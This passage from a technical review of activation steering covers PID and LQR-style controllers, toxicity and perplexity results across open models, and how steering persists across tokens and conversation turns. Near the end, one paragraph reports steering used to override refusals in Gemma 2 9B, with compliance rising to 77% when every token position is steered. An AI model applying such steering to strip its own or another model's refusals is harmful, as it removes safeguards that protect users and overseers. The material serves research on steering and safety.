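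| Text and method | Non-Chinese tokens | Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, tuned fixed strength | 11.2% | 68.1% |
| Wikipedia, adaptive strength | 10.6% | 69.1% |
| Wikipedia, best possible strength | 4.4% | 79.1% |
| Other web text, tuned fixed strength | 8.2% | 74.8% |
| Other web text, adaptive strength | 6.6% | 77.9% |
| Other web text, best possible strength | 3.9% | 82.4% |

On the other web text, adaptive strength produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese tokens than fixed strength. It closed about 40% of the gap to the best possible strength there, but only about 9% on Wikipedia, where the fixed strength had been tuned.

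Together, the refusal and language results suggest that steering should push the activation past the boundary by a margin and then stop, rather than use the minimum-norm perturbation. The language experiment only partly supports the need for a margin, because it didn't test a perturbation that stops just inside the Chinese basin. It also scored one predicted token at a time, so it didn't measure how long the change lasts in generated text.

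### Correcting an error that keeps returning

Another way to deal with drift is to keep measuring the error and correcting it. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, do this with a PID controller, a standard tool in engineering. Let $r(k)$ be the difference at layer $k$ between the mean activations for the desired and undesired behavior. The steering vector is

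$$u(k) = K_p\,r(k) + K_i\,\big(r(0) + r(1) + \dots + r(k-1)\big) + K_d\,\big(r(k) - r(k-1)\big)$$

The proportional term responds to the current error, the integral term to the sum of past errors, and the derivative term to the latest change in the error. Ordinary difference-of-means steering uses only the proportional term.

Proportional correction leaves a lasting error if the layers keep adding a disturbance. In a one-number example, each layer passes on whatever error remains after steering and adds $w$:

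$$r(k+1) = (1 - K_p)\,r(k) + w$$

The error settles at $r = w/K_p$. With $K_p = 0.5$ and $w = 1$, this is 2, because the controller then removes 1 at each layer and the layer adds 1 back. Setting $K_p = 1$ removes the whole error each time, as the minimum-norm rule does, but the next layer still adds 1.

The integral term keeps growing until the steering cancels the disturbance in advance. If the example starts with an error of 4, proportional correction alone still leaves an error of about 2 after nine layers. Adding an integral term with $K_i = 0.1$ reduces the error to 0.05 after six layers. The error then overshoots to −0.26 after nine layers and eventually settles at zero. The derivative term is meant to limit this overshoot by opposing rapid changes.

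Nguyen and colleagues saw the same pattern in an untrained 150-layer model and in Qwen2.5 3B. Proportional steering left a lasting error, the integral term removed it but overshot, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot. According to their theory, the integral term can cancel only the part of the disturbance that lies in directions the layer's Jacobian can produce.

In toxicity tests, the full controller lowered the share of toxic outputs from 4.2% to 0.5% in Gemma 2 2B and from 5.8% to 0.7% in Llama 3 8B. The closest method with only a proportional term reached 0.7% and 1.2%. The full controller's advantage over that method is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is suggestive at best. The full controller's text also had slightly higher perplexity in both models.

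Skifstad and colleagues object that this isn't feedback while the model is running. The errors come from training examples, and the resulting vectors are the same for every prompt. The integral term therefore corrects the average drift in the training data, which may differ from the drift on a new prompt.

### Does a controller that limits its pushes do less damage?

Unlike A-LQR, the simpler controller that Skifstad and colleagues tested against it doesn't penalize large pushes. It is a PID controller called S-PID, which measures the error as the model runs. The two compare as follows on ordinary toxicity prompts:

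| Model | Toxic outputs, S-PID | Toxic outputs, A-LQR | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, S-PID | Perplexity, A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.04% | 0.04% | 8.9 | 192.0 | 11.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80% | 0.18% | 9.0 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.66% | 0.12% | 9.0 | 375.9 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.66% | 0.12% | 6.7 | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.20% | 0.14% | 8.3 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
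| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.60% | 0.12% | 8.3 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.28% | 0.22% | 8.6 | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.32% | 1.12% | 7.7 | 6.7 | 7.9 |

A-LQR produced fewer toxic outputs in seven models and tied in the eighth. Its perplexity was higher than S-PID's in five models, but it avoided S-PID's collapse in two of the smaller ones. Lower perplexity doesn't always mean better text. In Llama 3.1 70B, S-PID's text also became more repetitive. The share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.77 to 0.61, while A-LQR kept it at 0.76.

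In Qwen2.5 32B, the largest model tested, A-LQR improved truthfulness more than S-PID but also lowered accuracy more on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 55.3 to 78.5 with S-PID and to 84.7 with A-LQR. MMLU accuracy fell from 82.8% to 79.2% with S-PID and to 75.4% with A-LQR. Qwen2.5 14B showed the same trade-off.

Skifstad and colleagues argue that A-LQR preserves more of the model's original reasoning because it explicitly minimizes its interventions. These results can't settle that, since each controller ran at its own tuned strength. A sweep over strengths on highly toxic prompts gives a fairer comparison. Here are pairs of settings that produced similarly low toxicity in four of the models, with the share of distinct word pairs in each case:

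| Model | Distinct pairs, unsteered | S-PID: toxic outputs, distinct pairs | A-LQR: toxic outputs, distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.63 | 4.7%, 0.58 | 4.2%, 0.63 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 2.7%, 0.54 | 1.3%, 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.65 | 1.0%, 0.63 | 1.5%, 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.76 | 0.0%, 0.67 | 0.0%, 0.76 |

A-LQR did better on three of these. This result and the earlier comparison on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B suggest that planning helps at low toxicity, though not in either Gemma model.

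Comparing the controllers at the same setpoint strength, $\lambda$, is misleading because A-LQR penalizes larger perturbations, so the same $\lambda$ has a weaker effect. At $\lambda = 1$, S-PID reduced toxicity more than A-LQR in all six models. In Llama 3 8B, S-PID reduced toxicity to 2.7% at $\lambda = 1$, while A-LQR reduced it only to 3.7% at $\lambda = 2$. At $\lambda = 2$, S-PID's text was mostly incoherent and A-LQR's was not, but some of that difference is due to A-LQR's weaker steering.

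The sweep measures toxicity and word variety, but not the control energy either controller used. It is therefore decent evidence for using the Jacobians to plan ahead, but much weaker evidence that low energy is what keeps the text from degrading.

### Drift across generated tokens

A-LQR's plan covers only one token at a time. Amo Alonso and Pavone write control over the whole answer as

$$s_{k+1} = \phi\big(s_k,\, F(s_k),\, u_k\big)$$

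where $s_k$ is the text so far, $F$ is the model, $\phi$ is the rule that picks the next token, and $u_k$ is the controller's input. Each input changes the text that every later correction has to work with, so small early errors can compound.

The network trained to approximate this kind of control reportedly ended with an average error about a tenth that of ordinary token-by-token generation. But it is a separate text generator that works in a compressed space, so we can't infer from this result how much planning over a whole answer would improve activation steering.

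Suppose 90% of any effect carries over from one token to the next. The effect of a single push of 1 then falls to 0.35 after ten tokens. Keeping the effect at 1 takes a further push of only 0.1 at each later token, for a total control energy of about 2 over 100 tokens. Pushing by 1 at every token builds the effect up to nearly 10 and uses an energy of 100. Because the effects accumulate, steering every token at full strength could overshoot badly, even if each push is the right size for a single token.

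In practice, the effects of steering don't decay at a fixed rate, and they can reach later tokens in two ways. Later tokens attend to the stored keys and values of the steered tokens, and the model also conditions on the words it wrote while it was being steered.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) shows how a single push could act like an added instruction through the attention route. An attention head outputs a weighted average of the values at earlier tokens. Suppose the last prompt token has weight 1 and value 0, and an added instruction token would have weight 3 and value 8. Giving the last prompt token weight 4 and value 6 produces the same output as adding the instruction token, whatever the other tokens contribute. Zhu and Zhu prove that one perturbation can do this for a single head if some direction changes the token's attention weight without changing its value.

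Steering that matches an instruction's effect at one token may not match it later in the answer, because attention weights depend on the attending token's query. The match stays exact only if the later token's query differs from the original one in certain directions. Otherwise, the error is at most proportional to the query's distance from the set of queries where the match is exact. Imitating a longer instruction or steering more tokens can shrink that set. The proof covers one head with the surrounding activations held fixed, so it doesn't guarantee that steering will match an instruction in the full model.

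The behavioral results are encouraging, though. Zhu and Zhu steered four models on five tasks for only a short span, starting at the last prompt token. Steering even one token often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, with less loss of general ability. Brief steering also influenced the format of final answers after a stretch of reasoning.

Something other than the stored activations may carry an effect that far. *VERS* (2026), which steers reasoning models by editing explanations of their activations, adds a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks in each answer. The researchers ran the same text of each answer through the model with and without the vectors. Right after a steered break, token probabilities changed by a median factor of 793. Elsewhere, the stored activations changed them very little.

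With that method, most of the lasting influence apparently comes from the text the model writes. The same may be true of the refusal example, since a response that opens by declining is likely to continue that way. The balance probably varies by task. In Jana and colleagues' vision-language experiments, much of the benefit seemed to come through keys and values.

*VERS* also tested whether steering fades or builds up over a long answer, using 120 mathematics questions and a limit of 6,144 tokens. The effect didn't fade. Repetition fell during the steered answers, while it stayed flat with a random vector. The researchers suggest that the edits may not accumulate because they affect only 3% to 5% of tokens. Since the steering continued throughout, the test shows that sparse, repeated edits can remain effective, but it gives little evidence of how long a single edit lasts.

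Steering at every token doesn't guarantee a lasting effect either. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that, at intermediate steering strengths, correct themselves partway through an answer while the steering is still on. Weaker steering has little effect, and stronger steering makes the text incoherent.

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes steering strongly at first and then more weakly in multi-step reasoning. The strong start fits the evidence that early tokens can determine the direction of an answer, and the weaker steering continues in case the early effect fades.

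A brief or narrow push may not be enough for some behaviors. When Skifstad and colleagues tried to override refusals in Gemma 2 9B, steering just the latest token at each step eliminated explicit refusals, but only 14% of responses did what the user had asked. Steering every token position, including those in the prompt, raised this to 77%.

### Drift across conversation turns

Over several turns, the model's earlier replies become part of the context, so a steering effect can build on itself. To test this, Herbster and colleagues had a steered copy of a model talk to an unsteered copy that played the user. The conversations lasted 5 turns for honesty and 10 for compassion.

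Adding a fixed vector to every token made the text very repetitive, both within replies and across turns. The two rules that steer only when the readout is low caused much less repetition and still maintained the intended trait. This fits the arithmetic for repeated pushes, since a rule that stops once the readout is high enough is less likely to build up an excessive effect. Repetition also tends to rise as a conversation gets longer, so the comparison included unsteered conversations.

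Both rules kept correcting tokens throughout the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering only the first reply would still affect the tenth. That may depend on whether the system keeps the keys and values from earlier turns. If it does, later replies can still draw on the steered activations. If it instead recomputes them from the transcript without steering, the earlier steering can affect later replies only through the text it produced.

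Those words may not be enough to keep the model on target. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a test that controlled the formality of Gemma 3 4B's text only through turn-by-turn feedback in the prompt. After five turns, barely half of the range of formality was reachable from at least 90% of starting prompts. The test involved no activation steering, but it suggests that conversation text can be a weak means of control, so a perturbation whose effect lasts only through the text might need to be reapplied in later turns.
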